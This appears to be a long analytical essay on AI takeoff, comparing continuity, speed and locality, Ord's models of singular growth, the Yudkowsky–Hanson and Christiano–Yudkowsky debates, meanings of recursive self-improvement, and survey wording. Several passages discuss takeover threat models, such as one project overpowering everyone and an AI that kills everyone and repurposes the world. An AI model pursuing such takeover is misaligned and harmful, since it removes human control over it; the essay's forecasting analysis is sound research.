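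Ten years of progress is a poor threshold for discontinuity in AI. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A model that jumped overnight from five-hour tasks to eight-week ones would be only two years ahead of the trend.

Matthew Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from past progress, with no single project suddenly pulling ahead. He gives GANs, a type of image generator, as an example of rapid but continuous progress. They produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, but each paper made only a minor improvement on the last. The condition about a single project concerns locality, which needs a separate measure. Barnett accepts that one country or company could still gain a large advantage in a continuous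 takeoff, as countries with rifles did even though rifles improved gradually.

Some people object to the word "continuous" because a mathematically continuous curve can be extremely steep. According to Issawiki, even a hard takeoff can follow a continuous function. An AI that improved a thousandfold in an hour could still pass through every level of capability in between.

A more serious objection is that extrapolation depends on which part of the past you extrapolate from. In 1800, someone extrapolating from eighteenth-century growth would have badly underestimated growth in the nineteenth century, though they might have been less surprised if they had studied the arrival of farming and expected growth to shift to a faster mode now and then. A forecast of continuous takeoff is therefore hard to check unless it specifies the quantity measured, the curve it should follow, the interval between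 measurements and the size of jump that would refute the forecast.

### Fast without a jump

Speed is progress relative to a fixed past pace, while a jump is a departure from the latest trend. Suppose economic growth starts at 3% a year and the rate rises by a little less than half each year, until it reaches 68% one year and 100% the next. That last year's growth would have taken 23 years at the original 3%, so the economy is growing very fast. But it would have taken only 1.3 years at the previous year's rate, so output is about four months ahead of the latest trend. Anyone who had noticed the pattern in the growth rates would have predicted the 100% growth exactly.

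The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous takeoff from fast but continuous takeoff. It argues that the case for AI as a threat to human survival has changed less than some observers think, because people who make that case have mainly become less confident that there will be a discontinuity. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that smooth takeoffs may take less time on average than discontinuous ones, because AI contributes to AI research from early on.

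In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how steep a takeoff could get. He distinguishes exponential growth from two faster kinds. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Some super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning it would reach infinity in a finite time, as hyperbolic growth does.

Models of AI improving AI often use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability. In that equation, all super-exponential growth is singular, because any r above 1 gives a hyperbola. Ord shows that other equations behave differently. If capability grows at a rate f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

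t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting capability to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, but growth still overtakes every exponential.

Few equations fall between exponential and singular growth in this way. But the equations also assume that each improvement instantly helps to produce the next, whereas people or AI systems must first design, train and test a better model. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the generation time. When the model includes it, growth is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the capability gains add up to infinity. If generation times shrink too slowly, growth isn't singular, however large the gains are.

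The table compares four feedback loops that start with a capability of 1.

| Generation time | Each loop multiplies capability by | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Exponential |
| 1 year | 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 | Super-exponential but not singular |
| 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months, and so on | 2 | 4 | Infinite | – | Singular |
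| The same, but never less than 3 months | 2 | 4 | 32 | 512 | Super-exponential at first, then exponential |

The singular case comes from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs that do research keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The loops finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 years and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. In the row above, capability grows enormously but stays finite because the AI gets only one loop a year. Capability's doubling time still shrinks toward zero, from a year to six months, then four months, then three. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to show that growth is singular.

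Early results are also a poor guide. After three years, one year before the singularity, capability on the singular path is only 4, lower than on either path with fixed generation times. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period can't establish whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about the curve.

These loops also show that growth can be mathematically discontinuous and still on trend. Capability rises in steps because it stays the same until a new version is ready. In the second row, the fifth step multiplies capability by 32, which is a mathematical discontinuity but fits the pattern of the earlier steps.

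Ord thinks generation times probably can't fall to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better. Designing a better pretraining run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking method could take decades. If generation time reaches a minimum and each loop still improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes a fast exponential, as in the last row. It later levels off as AI approaches some other limit. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

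Growth is singular if it reaches infinity in finite time. This depends less on the choice of scale than exponential growth does. Exponential growth becomes linear on a log scale, but if a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm. The quantity still has to cover a wide range of abilities. METR's time horizon could go to infinity just because an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and the AI might still be less intelligent than a person in other ways.

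Fast progress can be dangerous even if it is continuous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve of progress otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### The gap between the leader and everyone else

Locality is the degree to which takeoff happens inside one project rather than across the whole economy. One way to measure it is the leader's lead in time, meaning how long the runner-up needs to reach the leader's present level. Another is the leader's capability divided by that of the rest of the world combined. The lead in time is easier to estimate, but the ratio is closer to what people fear, that a local takeoff could let one project overpower everyone else.

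The same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability when takeoff is faster. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

A fast-growing project increases its share of the world's capacity for AI research only if it grows faster than everyone else. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the total and doubles its capacity every week. If everyone else's capacity also doubles every week, the project still has a millionth of the total a year later. If everyone else's doubles once a year, the project matches the rest of the world combined after about 20 weeks.

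Whether a takeoff is local is a separate question from whether it is secret. As Sarma and colleagues note, AI research could accelerate inside laboratories before companies deploy much of what it produces. If this happened in several laboratories at once, outsiders might see little of it even though no single project had pulled ahead.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

Yudkowsky and Hanson began debating "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion, on their shared blog in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability", in which "fast" meant weeks or hours. The AI would become far smarter than anything else around and quickly deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. Decades of progress within weeks would be a jump of more than ten years by AI Impacts' measure, so this scenario combines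 a jump, high speed and locality.

Hanson's model had the world economy doubling within months. His 2000 paper on growth, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, concludes that a dramatic shift to a faster mode of growth could well come within a century. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he later estimated that the next transition would last about a decade, and thought another could plausibly follow within a year or two. However, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a popular account, makes the debate sound like one about speed by describing Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolution.

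Hanson mainly rejected the idea that one project could overtake everyone else on its own. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his description of this scenario. A small team with a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a powerful new design for AI, which soon leads the team to other such designs. Within days to months, the team and its AI are better than everyone else combined at innovating or at stealing resources.

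Hanson objects that the rest of the world is also using AI to innovate and to protect itself. If better software makes further improvements easier for everyone, the team gains no relative advantage. It could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth. He also argues that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so no single discovery would improve all of them. He adds that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance.

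Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), supports this with history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each brought a big, lasting increase in the world's capacity to grow. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and better ways of sharing innovations seem to have been the main cause. Hanson calls these three cases useful but weak evidence.

Yudkowsky replied that knowledge spreads across borders, which keeps any country from getting far ahead of the others, whereas an AI project might keep its improvements to itself. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he instead compares self-improving AI to the origin of life and to the moment when human design joined evolution as a source of new designs. There he calls his own prediction a "local hard takeoff" and Hanson's a "nonlocal economic acceleration".

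The two men disagreed about speed (weeks versus a decade), but speed was not the central issue. In a discussion under the 2008 post *What I think, if not why*, a reply to Hanson reads "we're still talking about a local foom" and adds that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Two years is far longer than the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's definition. Yudkowsky also treated locality as a separate question later. *New report*, which announced his 2013 paper on intelligence explosions, lists "local" (one-project) and "global" (whole-economy) FOOM as alternatives to investigate.

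### Many systems instead of one

Eric Drexler, an engineer, expects AI to develop as many separate services. Before any single system could do every task, developers would have built specialized systems that do each task better than any general-purpose system. The services could still speed up AI research, because some would help build others. Drexler therefore treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the whole world works on improving a system, and at the other, a system improves itself with almost no outside help. This suggests that researchers could also measure locality by estimating how much of a project's progress comes from its own work and how much from other people's ideas, chips and data.

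The AI researcher Kaj Sotala draws roughly the same contrast between "individual" and "collective" takeoff. Systems in a collective takeoff might compete fiercely rather than cooperate.

Such a takeoff could also be extremely fast. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter describes a society of interacting AI agents in a simulated world whose computing resources grow hyperbolically. An outside observer would see an explosion in speed, but the agents would speed up too, so progress might seem normal to them.

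### Eight combinations

The table sorts takeoffs by continuity, speed and locality. A jump here means progress more than a year ahead of the latest trend in annual figures. A takeoff is fast if one calendar year brings at least as much progress as ten years at the old pace, and local if the leading project becomes more capable than everyone else combined. A dash means that none of these writers defends the combination.

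| Jump? | Speed | Where | Who holds or describes it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fast | One project | Yudkowsky in 2008 | A small team must outdo the rest of the world |
| Yes | Fast | Whole economy | Hanson, if the change in growth is abrupt | The breakthrough must spread before its developer gets far ahead |
| Yes | Slow | One project | – | Rivals have decades to copy the breakthrough |
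| Yes | Slow | Whole economy | – | Something must prevent the breakthrough from speeding up later research |
| No | Fast | One project | Barnett and Kokotajlo, as a possibility | Rivals start close behind |
| No | Fast | Whole economy | Christiano, Hutter, and Hanson if the change takes a decade | Discoveries must spread as fast as AI improves |
| No | Slow | One project | – | Rivals have decades to catch up |
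| No | Slow | Whole economy | Hanson as popular accounts describe him; Drexler, if AI services improve slowly | None obvious |

Hanson's place in the table depends on how long the change takes. If growth climbed steadily over ten years from 3% a year to a doubling every three months, each year would bring as much growth as about 1.6 years at the previous year's rate. Output would be about seven months ahead of the trend each year, too little to count as a jump. Christiano also pictures takeoff as continuous acceleration across the economy, and he based his output criterion on that picture.

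A slow takeoff inside one project is the hardest combination to sustain. Over several decades, rivals could hire away the leader's staff, steal its designs or make the same discoveries independently. The leader would probably need a lasting monopoly, for instance through control of the chip supply or a government ban on competitors.

A fast takeoff across the whole economy is difficult for the opposite reason. If capability doubles every month and rivals need six months to copy a discovery, the leader will be far ahead even though everyone is improving. For the takeoff to stay economy-wide, copying would have to speed up too, or progress would have to depend on factories and power plants that no single project controls. Hanson's scenario relies on developers usually selling access to their improvements, so it becomes less plausible if they can gain more by using each improvement to build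 the next.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Kokotajlo's argument for the local version, which is that a project should innovate faster the more innovations it has access to. A project that keeps its own discoveries to itself and also uses everyone else's would therefore pull further and further ahead, even without a sudden breakthrough.

### A gradual start and an abrupt finish

The same Issawiki entry describes a takeoff in which AI improves gradually until it is somewhat below human level, and then one system crosses a threshold and leaps ahead of all others. No row of the table fits this case, because the answers to all three questions change at the threshold. Forecasters can describe the periods before and after the threshold separately.

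Drexler thinks that if a fast takeoff happens, it will probably begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". By then, a capable group of people might be able to use earlier AI systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Governments would have had years to see that AI was transforming the world. Even so, safety methods that worked on the earlier systems might fail on one that had crossed the threshold.

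The final stage of takeoff is more local when it is short compared with the leader's lead. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind. If the final stage takes two weeks, the leader completes it before the rival starts it. If it takes a year, the rival starts it while the leader still has nine months to go, and has a much better chance of keeping up.

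## Disagreements that came from the definitions

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Paul Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds, and the two then discussed it online. They disagreed about how AI would develop and about what "slow" and "fast" should describe, and readers had trouble telling the two disagreements apart.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

In a related forum thread, a reader summarized Christiano as giving 70% to a soft takeoff and 30% to a hard one, and Kokotajlo as giving the reverse. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that Yudkowsky would give far less than a 30% chance that world output would double over four years before it first doubled over one year, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. The reader then guessed that Yudkowsky's position was 5% soft, 80% hard and 15% something else.

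Kokotajlo's 70% and Christiano's 30% aren't directly comparable because the two men defined a fast takeoff differently. Christiano used the output criterion, while Kokotajlo used an intuitive sense of "hard". By the output criterion, Kokotajlo would have given a fast takeoff about 85%, which widens the gap between them from 40 percentage points to about 55.

Only part of Christiano's other 70% was for slow takeoff. He gave perhaps 10–20% to each of several other strange futures, including one with no singularity and one in which a single world power halts growth before output ever doubles in four years. Neither of these two has a four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling, so subtracting them leaves about 30–50% for takeoffs that meet his own definition of slow.

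Bensinger gave a low figure because the output criterion requires so many conditions about technology, business and regulation to hold together. It might even require the first developers to care more about transforming the economy than about continuing their research. Yudkowsky gave regulation a lot of weight. He argued that governments that wanted to double output could already open their borders and allow more housing, and that if they stop people from building houses, they will stop AI too. This is a forecast about politics, and someone could accept it while expecting AI to improve gradually.

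The criterion also doesn't clearly classify Yudkowsky's central scenario, in which growth stays near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone and turns the world to its own purposes. If an AI's consumption of the solar system counts as output, output doubles within days and takeoff is fast. If output means goods and services for people, it falls to zero, and takeoff counts as neither fast nor slow.

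### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

Christiano used this phrase to express his claim that AI changes the world sooner on the slow view. He thought people mainly disagreed about what would happen before superintelligence, not after it. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous. Slow-takeoff views usually put AI's large effects further from the present, even if they put them earlier relative to superintelligence. The two sides also disagree about when superintelligence becomes reachable, so they can't use it as a common reference point.

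An example shows what each of them was holding fixed. Suppose superintelligence would take 12 years of research without AI. If AI helps gradually, it speeds up research evenly from 1 to 5 times that pace as the research advances. If AI helps suddenly, it contributes nothing for the first 11 years and then makes research 50 times as fast.

| Time from now | Gradual help | Sudden help |
|---|---|---|
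| AI doubles the pace of research | 2 years 1 month | 11 years |
| Superintelligence arrives | 4 years 10 months | 11 years 1 week |
| Time between the two | 2 years 9 months | 1 week |

The gradual takeoff lasts far longer but ends six years sooner, as Christiano's phrase implies. But the example assumes that both paths require the same amount of research. If someone discovers a design four years from now that makes the remaining research unnecessary, the sudden takeoff finishes ten months before the gradual one. On the gradual path, AI's effects then begin before the sudden takeoff and peak after it, which is how Yudkowsky said the graph should look. Christiano and Yudkowsky were therefore making different assumptions about AI research, and a better definition would not have shown which of them was right.

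### The disagreement that remains

Neither man stated his view in terms of every measure that writers have since used, so the answers in the table are inferences from what they wrote in 2018 and 2021.

| Measure | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | Possibly short, and not the main disagreement | Very short |
| World output | Doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Stays on trend until the end |
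| Physical technology | Speeds up before superintelligence | Changes little before superintelligence |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Years | Probably short |
| Milestones in AI research | Spread out | Bunched together |
| Progress multiplier | Climbs steadily | Stays low, then leaps |
| Continuity | No large jump | A large jump in AI's effects |
| Locality | Many competing developers | One research project |
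| Point of no return | After growth accelerates | Before growth accelerates |

The two differ in almost every row, so the dispute was about more than words. Most rows depend on whether AI that is almost able to transform the world would already have a large part of that effect. Christiano thought it would, because developers try to make each system as useful as possible. He argued that if someone can raise the money to build AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to build AI that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in those six months.

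Yudkowsky's main counterexample was chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but nowhere near 10% of humans' effect on the world. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has a tenth of its market value. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI for it. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the best available evidence, because a fairly small change in design had produced a very wide gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

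Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces can turn decay into growth. At 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations, and at 0.999 it shrinks by about the same factor. The comparison shows that a small improvement can turn decay into growth, but not that the growth would be fast. Chain reactions are fast because neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If AI improved itself by a factor of 1.001 every month, it would take 58 years to double in capability. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the factor to rise well above 1 soon after crossing it, or the generations to become very short.

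As of late 2026, AI short of superintelligence has become a large business and has sped up AI research, as Christiano expected, but world output has stayed close to its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected.

### "Slow", "smooth" and "long"

Raymond Arnold, a writer on LessWrong, had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant a takeoff that took more calendar time. Christiano expected both smoother progress and longer timelines, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. Seven years after Christiano's essay, Arnold asked people to stop using the term, because officials new to the subject would hear it as a prediction that they had plenty of time. He also thought a smooth takeoff might well be faster than an abrupt one.

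In the 12-year example, this is true of when superintelligence arrives but not of how long takeoff lasts. Gradual help brings superintelligence six years sooner, but the takeoff lasts almost three years instead of a week. The word "slow" therefore fits the length of that takeoff but is misleading about how soon it ends.

Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp", and would also have accepted "soft" and "hard". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" seemed accurate but had too many syllables to catch on. Readers then disagreed about which distinction the new words should mark.

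One reader cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI that is far better than people at everything, and preferred the terms "long duration" and "short duration". In this reader's example, developers reach superintelligence just by using more computing power. The first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34 and arrives a year later. Progress is perfectly smooth and takeoff is short, but takeoff might not begin for a long time because both amounts are so large. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has estimated, the increase would take nine or ten months. Arnold agreed that duration might be a key variable, but replied that "long takeoff" sounds too much like "long timelines".

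Another reader thought "smooth" would still suggest that ordinary people could keep track of events and stay in control. This reader preferred "external" for progress that comes from the wider economy and "internal" for progress that comes from inside an AI system. This distinction is close to the question of locality, and Arnold thought using these terms meant assuming too much about the mechanism.

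A third objection applies to every pair of terms. One person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months, so a choice between two words conveys very little. The reader who raised this objection prefers to give the time between a named start and end. Arnold's proposal would prevent one common misunderstanding, but a forecaster who predicts a smooth takeoff still hasn't said how long it will last.

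### Agreement about AGI, disagreement about what follows

A decade ago, people who disagreed about the danger of AI often disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In February 2026, Cotra observed that even people who worry relatively little about extinction now often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it is already here. She suspects that many of them expect AGI early but expect AI to transform the physical world very late. Some expect AGI only to keep the richest economies growing at 2% a year, or to add half a percentage point. At those rates, output would double every 35 or 28 years, so there would be neither a slow nor a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

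According to Cotra, this disagreement underlies many arguments about policy. If takeoff is fast, slowing AI down might give people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives, but if AGI adds only half a percentage point to growth, people have much less to adjust to. Two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still disagree about what governments should do.

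Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates what people who expect superintelligence soon claim about direction, such as that AI will automate AI research, from what they claim about speed and scale. Williams argues that the strongest skeptical arguments challenge only the claims about speed and scale. This fits Cotra's diagnosis, except that she thinks many skeptics expect no takeoff at all.

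Some of the disagreement shrinks when people name an event and a date. Patel expected a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, but found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They differ mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil puts it at 20%, and evidence that is four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would raise that to 50%.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

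In 2026 people have often argued about "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) rather than takeoff. RSI means AI improving AI, which can then improve AI further. An editor's introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) describes a widespread belief that RSI will lead to a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM". But people also use the term for much weaker forms of AI assistance. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who considers RSI "in the broadest sense" to be "a present phenomenon". At the time, Claude was writing about 70–90% of the code that Anthropic used to develop future models.

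The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses the term much more narrowly. He distinguishes delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, RSI and an intelligence explosion, and warns against inferring any of these from the one before. Even if AI could do every task that people know how to specify, he expects people to keep doing essential work between those tasks. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. When people use code written by one Claude model to train the next, the model that helps and the model that improves are different systems, and the company's staff are still involved in the process.

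At least four meanings are in use, and the evidence for them differs.

| Meaning of RSI | What would show it | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build its successor | AI writes code for new models | Clear |
| AI makes AI progress faster | A progress multiplier above 1 | Strong at Anthropic, though the size is uncertain |
| Each speedup helps to cause the next | A multiplier that keeps rising because of AI | Not established |
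| AI runs the whole process without people | Successive models built without human work | None |

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) defines RSI as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration" and thinks it has reached its early-to-middle stages. Linch's main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. This estimate supports the second meaning in the table, but "runaway" suggests the third and "autonomous" the fourth. METR found that AI was still mostly helping people do research.

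Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in February 2026 that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognizable event, and that in an important sense it had already begun, almost entirely out of public view. He thought it more useful to ask whether automation would speed up a familiar kind of progress or change the nature of AI. Ball illustrated the possibilities with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers make training about four times as efficient each year. The table converts Ball's examples into doublings.

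| Ball's example | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings a year | Pace compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 4-fold | 2 | 1 |
| AI raises the gain by 20% | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| AI doubles the gain | 8-fold | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ten times as many researchers bring ten times the gain | 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Ball describes an 8-fold gain as double the rate of improvement of a 4-fold gain, but it is only 1.5 times as many doublings (three instead of two). Twice as many doublings would be a 16-fold gain. His "double" therefore sounds the same as a software progress multiplier of 2 but is a smaller change.

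Mowshowitz agrees that RSI has no exact starting time but finds it useful to name a point when it has clearly begun. At that point, people are less and less involved, and observers should expect progress to keep accelerating through what would once have been many years of progress. Because this definition includes a forecast, two people with the same data could give different starting dates if they expect different things to happen next. Mowshowitz also separates the time until AI takes over AI research from the times until it has particular abilities, affects the physical world, passes the point of no return, visibly takes over or kills everyone.

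The choice of meaning could matter in practice. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A rule based on the broadest meaning would already cover the leading companies, while one based on the narrowest would cover no one.

### Christiano's 2026 forecast

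In November 2026 Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes superintelligence here as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He attributed his change of view to METR's findings and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

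Scoring this forecast on Christiano's 2018 criterion requires some inference. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and the first one-year doubling of world output begins immediately. If growth has stayed near 3% until then, output will have risen by only about 13% in the previous four years, so takeoff is fast. Takeoff could be slow if the one-year doubling came late enough for a four-year doubling to finish first.

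The forecast therefore implies up to a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff from superintelligence in the first year, if developers don't slow down. That is about as high as the 30% Christiano once gave to fast takeoffs at any date. If the chance of superintelligence stayed at one-third in each of the next two years, the cumulative chance would reach 70% by November 2029, and most of those takeoffs would probably be fast too. Christiano would then be closer to Kokotajlo's 85% than to his own earlier figure. This calculation assumes no deliberate slowdown, and worlds where AI takes over before output rises are as hard to classify as Yudkowsky's scenario.

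Christiano could reach this result without adopting Yudkowsky's view of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano still expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, which need not involve a jump or a single project far ahead of the others. But superintelligence might now arrive before weaker AI has had time to transform the economy.

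People who accept Christiano's criterion can disagree about whether takeoff has begun. In one forum discussion, a reader argued that it hadn't, because world output had not gone through any of the necessary doublings. Another thought it had, because fairly general AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first reader replied that if takeoff was already under way in a world that had changed so little, Christiano would call it fast.

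Arnold's vocabulary would not have prevented every misunderstanding either. Christiano told Patel that there was "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth". He meant that the transition was unlikely to be orderly, since he thought developers would probably have to slow it down in some way. Someone who had learned to use "smooth" for a takeoff without jumps could easily think he was predicting a sharp one.

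## How surveys and forecasting platforms word the question

People who answer a survey or forecast on a website usually have only the written question. They interpret each vague term for themselves, and readers of the results can't see which interpretation they chose. In an interview, by contrast, Christiano could have explained what he meant by "smooth".

### Takeoff in the AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which had 2,778 respondents. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated that round as the most recent large survey of experts. The survey's takeoff questions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply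 than human workers".

Two of the questions concern the world two years and thirty years after HLMI. The third presents the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct".

| Claim | Median answer in 2023 | What respondents had to decide |
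|---|---|---|
| AI is vastly better than humans | 10% after two years, 60% after thirty | How large a lead is "vast" |
| Technology worldwide advances dramatically faster | 20% after two years, 80% after thirty | Which technologies count, and how to average them |
| The feedback-loop argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | How likely "could" has to be, and when the five years begin |

Answers to the first row depend on how respondents read "vastly", because at HLMI machines already beat people at every task. One respondent might have a 20% margin in mind and another Chalmers's gap between a person and a mouse. The argument in the third row claims only that a tenfold speedup could happen, so someone who gives it a 15% chance could still call the argument broadly correct. The period it covers also starts when AI does nearly all research, which might be years before AI can do every task.

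A reader could cite the same survey as showing that researchers give a fast takeoff a 10%, 20% or about 50% chance. The survey's two time horizons are also so far apart that the pair of answers can't distinguish a three-year takeoff from a twenty-nine-year one.

### Two descriptions of full automation

The same survey contains strong evidence that wording affects forecasts. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, when machines can do every task, and others for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Both earlier rounds also had gaps of more than sixty years.

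Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Before the question about full automation, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that full automation required companies to adopt the machines, although both definitions include the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in the summary of their report, which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, by describing full automation as requiring economic deployment.

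Question format also affected the answers, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which its probability would reach certain levels. For HLMI, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. The takeoff questions fix the years, at two and thirty after HLMI, and this format has produced later dates. If the effect carries over, researchers would have predicted a faster takeoff had they given a number of years instead. Grace and colleagues used both formats for milestone dates and weighted them equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

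### Where surveys set the bar

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The table compares its definition of AGI with the HLMI definition and with one from a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

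| Wording | Work covered | Whom AI must beat | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| 2019 survey | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | None |
| 2026 panel | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional | Five times the cost of human labor |

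Suppose AI does 95% of all paid tasks slightly better than the median worker, at three times the cost. This AI would count as human-level under the 2019 wording but not under either of the others. The 2026 write-up also contains a second threshold, in a footnote that describes AGI as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The panel's question also asked for dates on the condition that a majority of panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance and, if it was met, a median date of 2050. In the write-up's heading, this becomes a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but the overall chance by then is only half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' 75% date was 2065, which gives an overall chance of 60% by that year. The overall chance therefore passes 50% in about 2057, roughly seven years later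 than the heading's date. The 2057 figure is approximate because it combines medians.

### "Rapid" progress and a misread question

The institute has also used three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) told respondents that the scenarios describe capabilities rather than adoption, and that a capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

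"Rapid" here describes how capable AI is at the end of 2030, not how fast it is improving. If AI stayed at the slow scenario's level until then and became superintelligent the next week, "slow" would be the right answer. The rapid scenario also doesn't imply a takeoff in economic output. Economists who assumed it forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, at which output takes 20 years to double.

One clause in an earlier version of this question led the institute to misreport the answers. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panelists had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and think that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected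 share is then 36%, which is the best answer under squared error, the institute's scoring rule. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Neither number matches the expert's 23% probability of rapid progress.

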